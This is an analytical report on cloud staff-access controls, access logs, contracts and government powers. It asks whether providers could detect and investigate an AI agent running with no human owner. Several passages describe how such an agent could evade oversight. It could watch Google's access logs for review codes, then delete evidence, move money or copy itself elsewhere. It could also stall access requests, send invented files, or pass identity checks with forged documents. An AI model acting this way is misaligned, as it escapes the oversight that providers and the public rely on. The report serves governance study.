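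There is good evidence of what the owners of smaller hosts could do, but poor evidence of what they actually do. Much of it comes from companies that also sell protected machines and so have a reason to stress the danger. The most useful independent source is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which reports tests of 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers. The tests mainly looked for ways that one customer could reach another's data, but the paper also describes access by providers. One provider confirmed that a single key of its own could log in to every machine in the cluster with full administrator rights. The paper also criticises designs that let a provider's employees see customers' logs and monitoring dashboards without permission. It doesn't report how often anyone uses such access. Leading AI laboratories take the risk seriously enough to rent bare-metal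 clusters and generally limit the provider to read-only access.

An ownerless agent might still find the marketplaces attractive, since some accept cryptocurrency. The server's owner could then read its memory, but the marketplace holds the account and payment records, so the owner may know nothing about the customer and have no grounds for suspicion. Unlike AWS, the owner also has a motive to steal from the agent. Lium tells customers never to put the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet on an ordinary machine, but an agent that pays its own bills may have to keep such keys within reach. An owner who looked inside could take the agent's money, and would have little reason to report what they had found.

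## How do access logs and approvals work where staff can still get in?

The owner of a marketplace server can look through a customer's files without the customer finding out. Staff at the large providers can also get into many services, mostly for support and repairs, but the providers record this access and sometimes ask the customer first. Google describes its arrangements in the most detail. Its Access Transparency logs show customers what staff did, Access Approval makes staff wait for the customer's consent, and Key Access Justifications lets the customer refuse staff the decryption key.

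### What Google records

Suppose the dental practice keeps its X-rays in Google's file storage and one won't open. The practice asks for help, and a Google engineer reads the file to find out why. An entry then appears in the practice's Access Transparency log.

Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives an example entry that identifies the file, the action (a read), the time and the reason (a support case, with its number). The entry doesn't name the person who read the file, but it shows that they work in engineering at Google LLC, have a desk in the United States and were in Canada at the time. The log also includes Google's AI support agents, without a location.

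A log entry does not always mean that an employee read customer data. Since November 2025, entries have included the type of permission behind each access, and "DATA_READ" means only that the employee could have read the data. The log also covers actions that involve no reading, such as suspending a customer's virtual machine.

In 2018 Google Cloud offered its logs of staff access only to customers with the more expensive support plans, but it now turns them on by default for every organisation. Within an organisation, only accounts with the Private Logs Viewer permission can read them. The customer can also set up an alert for new entries.

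### The reason codes

Google's staff must give a reason for each access, and the log shows it as one of five codes.

| Code | When Google uses it |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer asked for help. The entry can give the case number. |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google is investigating a technical fault or repairing damaged data. It does not share its internal ticket number. |
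| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google is responding to an outage or checking whether one affects the customer. |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is answering a legal demand. |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is looking into security, fraud, abuse or compliance. |

An inquiry into a suspected ownerless AI agent would almost certainly carry the code GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW, which covers complaints from other customers, "other signals of abusive activity", and checks that a customer is complying with Google's terms of service or with rules such as those against money laundering. An agent that attacked somebody's website or paid its bills in an odd way could prompt a review on any of these grounds. Lack of an owner is not a listed ground, but Google could probably review the agent under its terms of service if nobody answered for the account.

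Google Cloud (2025) calls such reviews rare but gives no number. In its example, an automatic detector flags a virtual machine that is mining bitcoin. Google then confirms that malware is using up the machine's capacity, and removes it. A review can therefore reach inside a customer's virtual machine, at least an ordinary one. In the example, the customer would want the malware removed, whereas an ownerless agent would itself be the customer.

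### An abuse analyst opens a suspect's file

Suppose an AI agent runs on an ordinary Google virtual machine and keeps its notes in a storage bucket (a container for files). Another customer complains of repeated attempts from that machine to break into their servers. Google writes to the account's contact address and gets no answer, so an abuse analyst decides to read the notes.

The analyst has no access by default. To get it, they must be on the right access list, use a trusted device and sign in with a physical security key. A tool then checks their role and stated reason. Google is inconsistent about whether a colleague must also approve. Google Cloud's 2025 account states as a principle that staff cannot reach customer data without another person's approval, but its list of steps requires this only for some tools. Elsewhere, Google Cloud makes the weaker claim that access by one person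 alone is "extremely difficult".

If the account has Google's default settings, the analyst can now open the file. The log will record that somebody at Google read it, with the reason code GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW, the time, and the analyst's job category and country at the time of access. Anyone with permission to view the account's logs can see the entry. In an ordinary company that might be the head of security, but here it could be the agent, if it holds the account's administrator credentials.

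If an account has turned on Access Approval, Google sends it a request before the analyst sees anything, either by email or as a message that a program can receive. The request includes the reason, the data the analyst wants to reach, the countries the analyst may work from and the date access would expire. In the sample in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*, that date is five days away. Approving a request for the bucket would also open every file in it. Requests can be answered through an API, so an AI agent could approve or refuse them without human involvement.

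An abuse analyst probably needs this approval, though Google Cloud's documentation should be clearer. The *Overview of Access Approval* promises that customer care and engineering teams will ask first, and an abuse analyst may belong to neither. But the listed exceptions do not include abuse reviews. Google also tells customers that they can choose to approve only requests from their own support cases, which suggests that staff ask in other cases too. In a whitepaper, Google Cloud (2020) excused staff from asking during a security incident, but the current exceptions no longer mention this.

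Google Cloud treats an access request as dismissed after 14 days without activity, so the agent would not need to refuse it. The rule is sensible when a customer's administrator is on holiday, since silence should not count as consent. But in an ownerless account, nobody is there to reply, so the analyst stays locked out.

### Refusing the key

Key Access Justifications controls use of the encryption key. When a customer manages its own key, the storage service holds only the encrypted file and must send a request to a key manager to decrypt it. Google attaches a reason code to each request, and the customer sets a policy listing the codes it will accept.

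A sample policy in Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* accepts only two codes, one for the customer's own use of its data and one for routine work by Google's automated systems. The analyst's request would fail under that policy. Google warns that refusing either code makes the service unavailable, and that refusing GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE makes it harder to recover from outages. It mentions no such problem with refusing a review.

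The analyst might try resetting the suspect's administrator account and logging in as the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, for seven days after a Google administrator resets an organisation's top-level account, requests that appear to come from the customer carry the code MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS. A policy that accepts only CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS would still refuse the key.

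Most customers don't have this protection. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, it comes only with Assured Workloads, a service for customers with special regulatory needs. It also applies only when stored data is decrypted for use. If the agent has already loaded its notes into memory, the policy doesn't control access to the readable copy there.

The policy also depends on Google attaching the codes honestly. If Google's own key service holds the key, Google enforces the policy too. Some customers keep their keys with an outside company, such as Thales or Fortanix, whose system decides whether to allow each request. That system could refuse a request marked as a review, but if Google mislabelled a review as the customer's own request, the outside company would have no obvious way to tell.

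### Cases without a log entry or a request

Exceptions to these controls can let staff reach stored data without the customer's "explicit consent", although Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* describes the controls as designed to prevent this. The table combines these exceptions with those in Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*.

| Case | Does the customer get a log entry? | Must staff wait for consent, if Access Approval is on? |
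|---|---|---|
| Support case | Yes | Yes |
| Abuse review | Yes | Probably |
| Urgent outage | Yes | No, except under some European data-protection packages |
| Legal demand | Yes, if the law lets Google tell the customer | No |
| Google's standard automated systems | No | No |
| Query not aimed at one customer's data, such as an average across many | No | No |
| Reading the names of projects, machines or buckets | No | No |

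In emergencies and for legal demands, Google marks the access request "auto-approved" and lets staff proceed. The customer can see this afterwards, unless a court order or law forbids it.

The exception for automated systems may matter most in abuse work. Google requires several people to review these systems' code, but their accesses do not appear in the customer's log. Google's memory scanner, for example, could in principle search a suspect's machine without creating an entry. The boundary between staff and automation is also becoming less clear. Google logs access by its AI support agents much as it logs access by employees, but it does not specify whether an AI system that investigated abuse would count as staff or as standard automation.

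Access logs also have gaps in coverage. Google has extended Access Transparency one service at a time, and added its AI chips only in September 2025. Google Cloud's *Supported services* warns that staff access to data in its platform for AI agents "isn't always logged". Records of staff access would therefore be less reliable for an agent built on that platform than for one that kept files in ordinary storage.

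### Microsoft's exception for abuse

Microsoft's equivalent of Access Approval is Customer Lockbox. On Azure, it covers virtual machines, storage and hosted OpenAI models, among other services. The customer needs a paid support plan and has to turn the feature on.

A Microsoft engineer who cannot solve a problem with ordinary tools requests temporary permission through an internal system, and a manager may have to agree. If the work requires customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's approvers. If they don't answer within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

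Microsoft lists the cases in which it does not send such a request. They include legal demands, accidental exposure (for instance, when an engineer investigating a network fault captures some of a customer's traffic) and emergencies, which Microsoft calls "break glass" events. Microsoft says the purposes of emergency access include restoring a service, preventing data loss and investigating "a security or abuse incident".

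An abuse analyst at Microsoft could therefore have a way around the customer's consent that Google's current rules do not seem to offer. The wording may be recent, since an earlier version of Microsoft's page did not mention abuse under emergencies, and neither does an April summary by the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft may have changed its practice or only described it more fully. The exception is also for urgent action outside standard procedures, and it is doubtful that a quiet agent that paid its bills would count as an emergency.

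Customer Lockbox logs requests and the customer's answers, so an access that needs no request would not appear there. Microsoft runs a stricter version for email, Teams and its other office services. A request expires after 12 hours, an approved engineer gets access for at most four hours, and the customer's audit log records the engineer's actions under the name "Microsoft Operator".

### AWS keeps the record inside the company

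AWS also logs staff access on services that its employees can enter, but mostly for its own use. Programs on each server send records of an employee's actions straight to a central store run by AWS's security team, so an employee who tampered with the server could not easily erase records already sent. An alarm goes off if the logging program stops. The security team and the employee's managers receive regular summaries. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and separate teams run the systems that grant access and those that monitor it.

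AWS shows customers much less about staff access than Google does. CloudTrail, the customer's activity log, records when AWS support staff use the special roles set up for them, and customers can disable those roles. But AWS says that support staff have no access to customer data. Its description of the controls on engineers who enter a service does not mention showing the customer an entry for each access. The dental practice would have to trust AWS's own security team to notice an engineer browsing its appointments.

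### Does logging stop misuse without getting in the way?

The argument for logging is that it discourages improper access without hindering justified access. The first claim is plausible. A Google engineer who wanted to browse the practice's X-rays out of curiosity would have to give a reason. Support access works only while a support case is open, and only for staff linked to that case. The practice could also notice a case number it didn't recognise. A separate security team at Google investigates suspicious access and can refer serious cases to the police.

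An engineer who could pass off the access as a review would find it easier to deceive the practice, which would have no support case of its own to check against the log entry. It would have to ask Google or trust Google's internal checks. Many customers may not read the log at all. *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency* (Harrison, 2025) reports that administrators who reviewed every access often had to handle requests for non-sensitive data as well as sensitive data, which could add to their workload. Google responded with a mode in which staff proceed without asking, and the customer can revoke access and start requiring approval if it sees something it dislikes in the log.

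How much misuse these controls prevent is unknown. Google, Microsoft and AWS describe them but give no figures for how often staff open customer data improperly or how often they are caught. In an ownerless account, any deterrent would have to come from inside the provider.

The second part of the claim holds for logs, which do not delay an engineer or an abuse analyst, but not for approvals. Google's Access Approval can delay both kinds of staff, and Google tells customers that its service guarantees do not cover disruption the feature causes. It advises against using the feature where a customer needs fast help. A suspect can also use it to block a review that most people would consider justified. Microsoft avoids this problem by not always asking customers for approval, which leaves them with a weaker promise.

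Logging also does little to restrain the company itself. Google chooses the reason codes and the exceptions, and it has changed the exceptions before. By changing a rule, it could let its analysts open a suspect's stored files without asking, unless the customer's keys were out of its reach. AWS, by contrast, would have to build and install new software to read a Nitro instance's memory.

### Could the log warn a suspect?

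On Google Cloud, access logs could alert a customer to an investigation. The logs are on by default, entries appear in close to real time, and the code GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW makes it fairly plain that Google has suspicions. The listed exclusions don't cover abuse reviews or provide for delaying an entry during an inquiry.

An agent could use the log only if it had permission to read it and its software checked for new entries. Many agents would have neither, because a careful developer gives a program only the permissions it needs. An agent that had rented its own account would have every permission. It could set an alert on the review code and respond within minutes by deleting its notes, moving its money or starting a copy with another provider, as a human fraudster could.

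An approval request would warn the agent before the analyst has read anything, while the agent can still destroy the evidence. A log entry would appear only after the analyst has opened the file, so Google would keep what it had seen but could not keep the rest of the inquiry secret. On Azure, an analyst acting under the abuse exception would send no request, and on AWS, the customer would not see entries in the internal log.

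Google's analyst could learn some things before creating a log entry, since billing records and traffic volumes are metadata and Google does not log when staff read the names of machines and buckets. The analyst could also have the agent's virtual machine suspended before opening its files. The suspension would appear in the log, but the suspended agent could not read the log. A second copy running elsewhere with the same credentials could, unless Google had also locked it out of the account.

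## What do contracts and laws allow that the design prevents?

AWS permits its staff to do some things that the Nitro System prevents. For example, the fraud-and-abuse exception on AWS's privacy page could well cover an inquiry into a suspected ownerless AI agent, but the investigator would have no way to look inside the agent's instance if it ran on Nitro.

AWS's standard contract, the Customer Agreement, sets slightly different limits. In it, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. This promise has no exception for fraud and abuse, but it allows access for maintenance, which the privacy page rules out. AWS could argue that stopping an abusive customer is part of providing the service to everyone else. That argument would be fairly convincing if the agent were attacking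 other customers, but much less so if it paid its bills and caused no trouble.

The difference matters most on services that staff can enter, such as managed databases.

### The Nitro clause

In May 2023, AWS (2023) announced that it had added Nitro's restrictions to its Service Terms, which apply to every customer. AWS states there that its staff have "no technical means or APIs" to see, copy or change what a customer keeps on a Nitro instance or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to one. The clause is now section 96 of the terms, which AWS (2026) last updated on 11 May 2026, and its wording has not changed.

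The clause has no exception for abuse or legal orders, and hardly needs one, because it describes what staff are able to do, not what they are allowed to do. But it is in the present tense, and AWS does not promise never to build a way for staff to get access. If it did build one, the clause would become false, and AWS would have to withdraw it or be in breach.

Withdrawing it would be easy, because AWS can change its terms at any time by posting a new version, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the service. The agent in an ownerless account would presumably accept new terms just by continuing to run. AWS does promise 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality", and a customer could argue that the absence of staff access is one. However, AWS can shorten the notice in an emergency, to avert harm to its services, or to comply with the law.

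### What a breach would cost AWS

Suppose an AWS employee managed to read the dental practice's X-rays on a Nitro instance. The Nitro clause sets no penalty, so the practice would have to rely on the Customer Agreement, which offers AWS's services "as is", with no warranty that content will be secure. Under that agreement, AWS accepts no liability for lost profits, lost goodwill or the value of the content, and it caps any other damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the practice's instance costs $100 a month, it could recover at most $1,200.

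Customers who contract with AWS's main US company generally have to bring claims in individual arbitration instead of court. An arbitrator could also order AWS to stop. Customers in the European Union have a stronger position because neither the disclaimers nor the cap limits AWS's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Secretly building a tool to read customers' memory would presumably count as wilful. Outside the EU, the cap also doesn't apply where the law forbids such limits.

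The practice would first have to discover the breach, and it would have almost no way to do that from inside its instance. The clause is therefore a weak financial deterrent. It probably has more effect as a public statement of fact, because one employee with evidence could show that it was false, and AWS would then lose far more in business than in damages.

An ownerless account might have nobody to bring a claim. Customers have to confirm that they can lawfully enter into contracts, and an AI agent presumably cannot. A person who opened the account and later abandoned it generally remains responsible for everything that happens in it, authorised or not.

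### Powers that do not depend on looking inside

Under its Acceptable Use Policy, AWS (2021) may investigate any suspected violation and remove or disable the content or resource involved. The policy bans activities such as fraud, spam and breaking into other people's systems, but it does not ban running software that nobody directs. AWS would therefore need a different ground for acting against an ownerless agent, and its contract contains several.

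AWS can ask a customer for information and materials related to their content to check that they are complying with the agreement. This partly makes up for the lack of access on Nitro, because the customer can show AWS staff what they cannot read themselves. The dental practice could easily answer such a request, but an AI agent could send invented files, and AWS would have no way to compare them with what was in the instance's memory.

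If AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the law or its terms, it can ask the customer to remove it. If the customer has not done so within two business days, AWS may remove the content itself, and it can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services. On a Nitro instance, AWS staff cannot delete individual files because they have no means to modify content, but the terms let AWS suspend the service when it cannot remove the content.

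AWS can also suspend an account immediately upon giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use endangers other people's systems, exposes AWS to liability or "could be fraudulent". Customers must give accurate information when they register, so an agent that had invented a name and address would already be in breach. AWS can also suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or is being dissolved. AWS probably wrote this clause with unpaid bills in mind, but it would also apply to an agent that a start-up left running when it closed.

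Even without any of these grounds, AWS can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It does not have to establish what the instance is running or whether anyone is responsible for it. Notice by email takes effect when AWS sends it, even if the customer never receives it, so a suspension does not have to wait for a reply. On Google Cloud, by contrast, an analyst may be unable to open a suspect's files if a request for access goes unanswered.

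The table compares AWS's permissions with its abilities.

| Action | Do AWS's terms and policies allow it? | Can AWS do it on a Nitro instance today? |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory to investigate abuse | Yes on the privacy page, arguably in the Customer Agreement | No |
| Ask the customer for copies of content | Yes, if the request is reasonable | Yes, but it depends on an honest answer |
| Delete one prohibited file | Yes, usually after two business days | No |
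| Suspend the account | Yes, immediately, on the listed grounds | Yes |
| End the contract | Yes, for any reason with 30 days' notice | Yes |
| Give content to a government | Yes, if the law or a binding order requires it | No, for memory and encrypted volumes |

Enforcement can begin with an outside report. In 2021, the Washington Post found an Islamic State propaganda website on AWS's servers, and the site was later disabled for violating the Acceptable Use Policy, according to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*. Anyone could read the site, so AWS did not need access to the machine that hosted it. An agent that sent spam or attacked other computers would also leave evidence outside its instance.

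### The CLOUD Act

Governments can also demand customers' data. Many of AWS's customers outside the United States worry about the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which the US Congress passed in March 2018. Under this law, a provider that has to produce data for US authorities must do so even if it stores the data abroad. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* points out that the law applies to any provider with operations in the United States, including European ones. The Act also lets the US government make agreements with other countries, whose authorities can then send orders for content directly to US providers in cases of serious crime.

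US investigators need a warrant to obtain content. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred and that a particular account holds evidence of it. Suspicion that an AI agent has no owner would probably not be enough. Evidence that the agent had broken into a bank's computers might be, although a judge could ask who had committed the crime.

AWS says it can answer legal demands only where it has the technical ability. On that view, a warrant for the memory of a Nitro instance would produce nothing, but a warrant for readable files on a service that staff can access might well succeed. So might a demand for names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing details, which AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* classify as account information rather than customer content. For an ownerless agent, these details might be false or years out of date, but the payment records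 could still provide a lead.

AWS reports that since 2020, when it started publishing the figure, it has given the US government no content that enterprise or government customers stored outside the United States. The figure does not cover content stored there or content belonging to private individuals, and AWS acknowledges that a limited number of requests lead to disclosure. AWS credits legal protections and US Justice Department policy as well as its technical controls, so the figure is not good evidence of how much Nitro contributes.

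When a government asks for a business customer's content, AWS tries to redirect the request to the customer, and it notifies the customer if the law allows. The Justice Department's 2017 guidance tells prosecutors to approach the business before its cloud provider, except in special circumstances. This works well for the dental practice, which can hire a lawyer to contest the demand. If an account had no owner, AWS would have nobody to redirect the request to, and its notice might warn the AI agent.

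AWS also notes that the CLOUD Act gives authorities no new power to make providers decrypt communications. A government might still have that power under another law.

### Could a government order a provider to build access?

To read a Nitro instance's memory, a government would have to make AWS change its system. NCC Group's assurance does not cover changes AWS is compelled to make. No such order to AWS is public, but the United States and the United Kingdom have each tried to make Apple weaken its security.

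In February 2016, a US federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system without the limits on guessing the passcode, and sign it so that the phone would accept it. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple challenged the order, but in March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In February, another magistrate judge, in New York, had refused a similar request in a drug case.

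The FBI wanted Apple to make signed software for one device, and Nitro's rules forbid such one-off builds. AWS could argue that its burden would be heavier than Apple's, because it would have to abandon that rule or put the software on every customer's host. But a court might find it easier to require AWS's help, because AWS owns its hosts and maintains them every day, while Apple had sold the phone and no longer controlled it.

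British law is more explicit. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires the company to be able to help with warrants. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud files on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the files. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature for British users.

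The judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount that Apple brought a legal claim in early 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, the Financial Times then reported that the government had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, but it has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. It expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

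British users therefore lost the protection long before any court had decided whether the government could demand this. They also received no official explanation, because for almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress say that Britain allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but barred it from giving Congress further details. A cloud provider under a similar order might be unable to tell its customers. If AWS removed the Nitro clause from its Service Terms, customers might notice, but they would not know why.

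Apple could comply, or appear to, by withdrawing an optional feature, because it already held the keys to the ordinary version of iCloud. AWS has no version of Nitro that gives staff access, so it would have to write new software or stop offering the service in that country. But AWS would find compliance easier in one respect, because the readable data on an ordinary Nitro instance is in a machine that AWS owns, whereas the keys Apple lacked were on its users' devices. AWS could therefore build access without changing anything that belongs to the customer. With a confidential virtual machine, the government would probably also need the chip maker's help.

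Both governments also wanted evidence about people, and neither was trying to stop a program that was doing harm at the time. An order that leads to years of litigation would be of little use against an active AI agent, especially when AWS can suspend the account immediately. Such an order would be more useful to a government that wanted a permanent ability to inspect rented machines, and it would then affect the dental practice as much as any suspect.

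### Why AWS made these promises

If a dental practice in Germany keeps patient records on computers rented from an American provider, one of the provider's employees might look at them, or an American court might order the provider to hand them over. A strict policy against staff access helps with the first problem but not the second, because the provider must still obey a valid order. If staff have no means of accessing the instance, they can't read the records there or retrieve them for a court.

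AWS had designed Nitro without operator access by 2017, so concern about foreign governments may not have been the original reason. That concern better explains why AWS later put the promise in writing. In November 2022, AWS made a "Digital Sovereignty Pledge", which included encryption of data everywhere and verifiable control over who can access it. Six months later, AWS presented NCC's review and the Nitro clause as progress on that pledge. In the same announcement, it promoted a way for customers to keep their encryption keys outside AWS.

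AWS offers its privacy page for a similar purpose, to customers who must assess the risks of data transfers under the *Schrems II* judgment. In that 2020 case, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because of concerns about American surveillance.

AWS now has a European Sovereign Cloud, based in Brandenburg, Germany, with separate infrastructure and billing, and staff who live in the EU. AWS restricts staff access and the movement of data there more tightly than in its ordinary regions, and repeats the Nitro claim in the service's documentation. Separate billing may matter to customers who want to keep metadata in Europe, since Nitro doesn't hide it. Some rivals rely more on who runs the service. In France, for example, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu,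 which uses Microsoft's.

Storing data in Europe does not by itself exempt AWS from the CLOUD Act, because the company operates in the United States. AWS's stronger argument against handing over the content of a rented machine is that it cannot read it. It would lose that argument if it built a tool to read the memory of suspected AI agents, even if it used the tool only once. A court could then order AWS to use the tool on another customer.

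This gives AWS a strong commercial reason to refuse even a narrow exception for dangerous agents. AWS has accepted human review for some AI models on Bedrock, but only for customers who agree to it. An agent trying to stay hidden would probably not agree to have its memory inspected.

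## What could an investigator do about a suspected ownerless AI workload?

Suppose one Nitro instance with eight GPUs runs continuously for 30 days on an AWS account, using 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours. At an invented price of $5 per GPU-hour, the bill is $28,800, and it is paid on time. AWS writes to the account's contact address about a routine matter and gets no answer, even after two reminders. An AWS abuse investigator then has to consider whether the instance is running an AI agent with no owner.

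The silence alone probably breaks no rule. The AWS Customer Agreement requires each account to have a valid email address and form of payment, and an address can be valid even if nobody reads the mail sent to it.

### What the investigator can find out

To learn what program is running, an investigator would normally examine the machine's memory and disks. On Nitro, operators can read neither, provided the account encrypts its volumes. EC2 does measure the instance from outside. AWS lists processor use and disk operations among these measurements, and EC2 also reports network traffic by default. It does not report how much memory the operating system is using, and AWS says the customer has to install a program inside the instance to get that figure. The same goes for the GPUs' power draw, temperature and memory use, which AWS's *CloudWatch solution* collects through a program that the customer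 installs.

GPU readings could help an investigator tell whether the workload is training an AI model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU and used them to build a classifier that recognises training. It was right 98.2% of the time. Their method assumes that the cloud provider can see the readings. On a Nitro host, the customer's instance communicates with the GPUs directly, so AWS would probably need the customer's cooperation or a sensor of its own.

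Such a sensor exists, at least in a laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. Using five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. AWS owns its servers, so it could fit probes without accessing customer content. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU and models of up to 21 billion weights, and a server with eight GPUs running a much larger model might behave differently.

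If the probe indicated inference, the investigator could set aside the possibility that the account belonged to a laboratory training a new model. But a company running a customer-service chatbot would produce the same reading as an ownerless agent.

Identifying the model is harder. The instance type sets an upper limit on the model's size, because the weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory. Network records might show that the machine downloaded 700 gigabytes on its first day from a site that distributes open-weight models. That would suggest a model of about 700 billion weights at one byte each, though the download could also be a collection of documents. Gargiulo and Kulp cite laboratory attacks that recovered a neural network's structure or weights from physical signals. AWS would have to run a research project to use such an attack on a customer, and might learn only that the customer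 runs a model anyone can download.

The best evidence of what the machine is doing comes from other people. If it tries to break into a website, the site's owner can send AWS the logs. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, AWS then links the activity to an account partly through the IP address in use at the time. AWS also has records of the account's calls to AWS services, which would show an attempt to rent more machines, and it may be able to scan content the account stores in some of them. But an agent that translated documents for paying customers would give nobody a reason to complain, and its network traffic would look like that of any small online business.

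Evidence of who directs the machine comes mainly from the account. The payment company may have checked somebody's identity. Connection records might show that somebody in Leeds connects to the instance at about nine every weekday, which would suggest an employee. A lack of such connections is much weaker evidence, because many businesses leave a working server alone for months.

| Question | What operators cannot read | What they still have | What it can settle |
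|---|---|---|---|
| What program is running? | Memory and encrypted disks | Instance type, processor and network use, possibly GPU power | Whether the machine is busy, and possibly whether it is training a model, running one or doing other work |
| Which model is it? | The weights | Size of the GPUs' memory, size and source of downloads | An upper limit on the model's size, and sometimes a likely candidate |
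| What is it doing? | Prompts, outputs and the content of encrypted traffic | Addresses it contacts, calls to AWS services, complaints | Whether it has harmed somebody who complained, but little about quiet work |
| Who directs it? | Instructions and messages on the machine | Account details, payer, sign-ins, replies | That somebody is responsible, if that person comes forward, but not that nobody is |

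Heavy GPU use would not make the account conspicuous either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could detect misuse, such as searching for flaws in software, from unusually heavy inference, and concludes that such use may not be exceptional enough to stand out. An ownerless agent might not be misusing anything, which would make it even harder to recognise.

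### Why content might not settle ownership

If the investigator could read the machine's contents, they might answer most of these questions in an afternoon. The files would show which program and model were running, and the prompts and logs would show what the agent had been working on. It could still be unclear whether anyone controlled the agent.

The weights would not help an investigator tell whether the workload has an owner, since thousands of other customers might be running an identical copy. The prompts might contain instructions to run a translation business, pay its own bills and never wait for approval. The developer who wrote them might have died, or might still be checking the profits every week. Messages signed "Anna" might come from the founder or from another program. Even a note in the agent's files saying that its creator was dead might be a mistake, or part of a novel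 it was translating.

Content can more easily show that an agent has an owner than that it has none. An instruction sent yesterday by someone the investigator can telephone would be enough to show that there is an owner. Six months without an instruction would not prove that there is none, because the owner might be in hospital or satisfied with how things are going. Proof that there is no owner would have to come from outside the machine, but content could still supply leads, such as a name, a cryptocurrency wallet address or the date of the last message that a human seems to have written.

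Even with all the facts, an investigator might not know who legally counts as the customer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that trade, notes that the rules on identifying customers and preventing money laundering assume a human account holder. When an agent controls an account and makes its own payments, the "customer" could be whoever deployed it or the company that provides its model. If the person who deployed it has died, their heirs might own the business without knowing it exists.

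### A thousand false alarms

No investigator can study every account in this detail, so a provider would first need an automatic rule to pick out suspects. Google already uses rules of this general kind against spam and fraud. Its *Policy violations FAQ* describes algorithms based on the resources most legitimate customers use, a project's past usage and the typical behaviour of malicious projects. A rule for ownerless agents might flag accounts where payment is automatic, messages go unanswered and no person has signed in for three months.

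Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of them ownerless, and the rule flags 90% of the ownerless accounts and 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented and favorable to the rule.

- Ownerless accounts flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Other accounts flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The rule wrongly flags only one owned account in a thousand, yet about 99% of its flags are wrong. Owned accounts outnumber ownerless ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are ownerless accounts. For half the flags to be right, the rule could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 owned accounts.

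Real classifiers make more mistakes than this. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06% on the easier task of recognising training. At that rate, the provider would flag about 30,600 owned accounts, and one flag in 3,400 would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider could set a stricter threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers, but it would then miss more of the cases it is looking for.

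The figure of ten ownerless accounts may also be too high. If none exist, every flag is wrong. Without known cases, a provider could not test whether its rule caught 90% of ownerless accounts, or any at all.

### Sorting the flags

If a platform let staff read memory, they could inspect the flagged accounts one at a time. They might find that 900 of the 1,000 owned accounts ran websites, databases or video software, and no AI agent. Inspection would clear those customers without any effort on their part, but strangers would have looked through their files. That would leave 109 accounts running agents, nine of them ownerless.

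On Nitro, the provider would have to ask all 1,009 customers to show who was responsible for their account. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 owners do so in time and the other 40 don't, perhaps because the message went to a former employee. Suppose also that two of the nine ownerless agents pass the check with forged documents or a dead owner's, which is plausible given that AISI already tests whether models can pass identity checks. That would leave 47 unverified accounts, seven of them ownerless.

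| Method | Owned accounts still under suspicion | Ownerless accounts still under suspicion | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata rule alone | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Rule and inspection | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Rule and verification | 40 | 7 | 15% |
| Rule and both checks | 4 | 7 | 64% |

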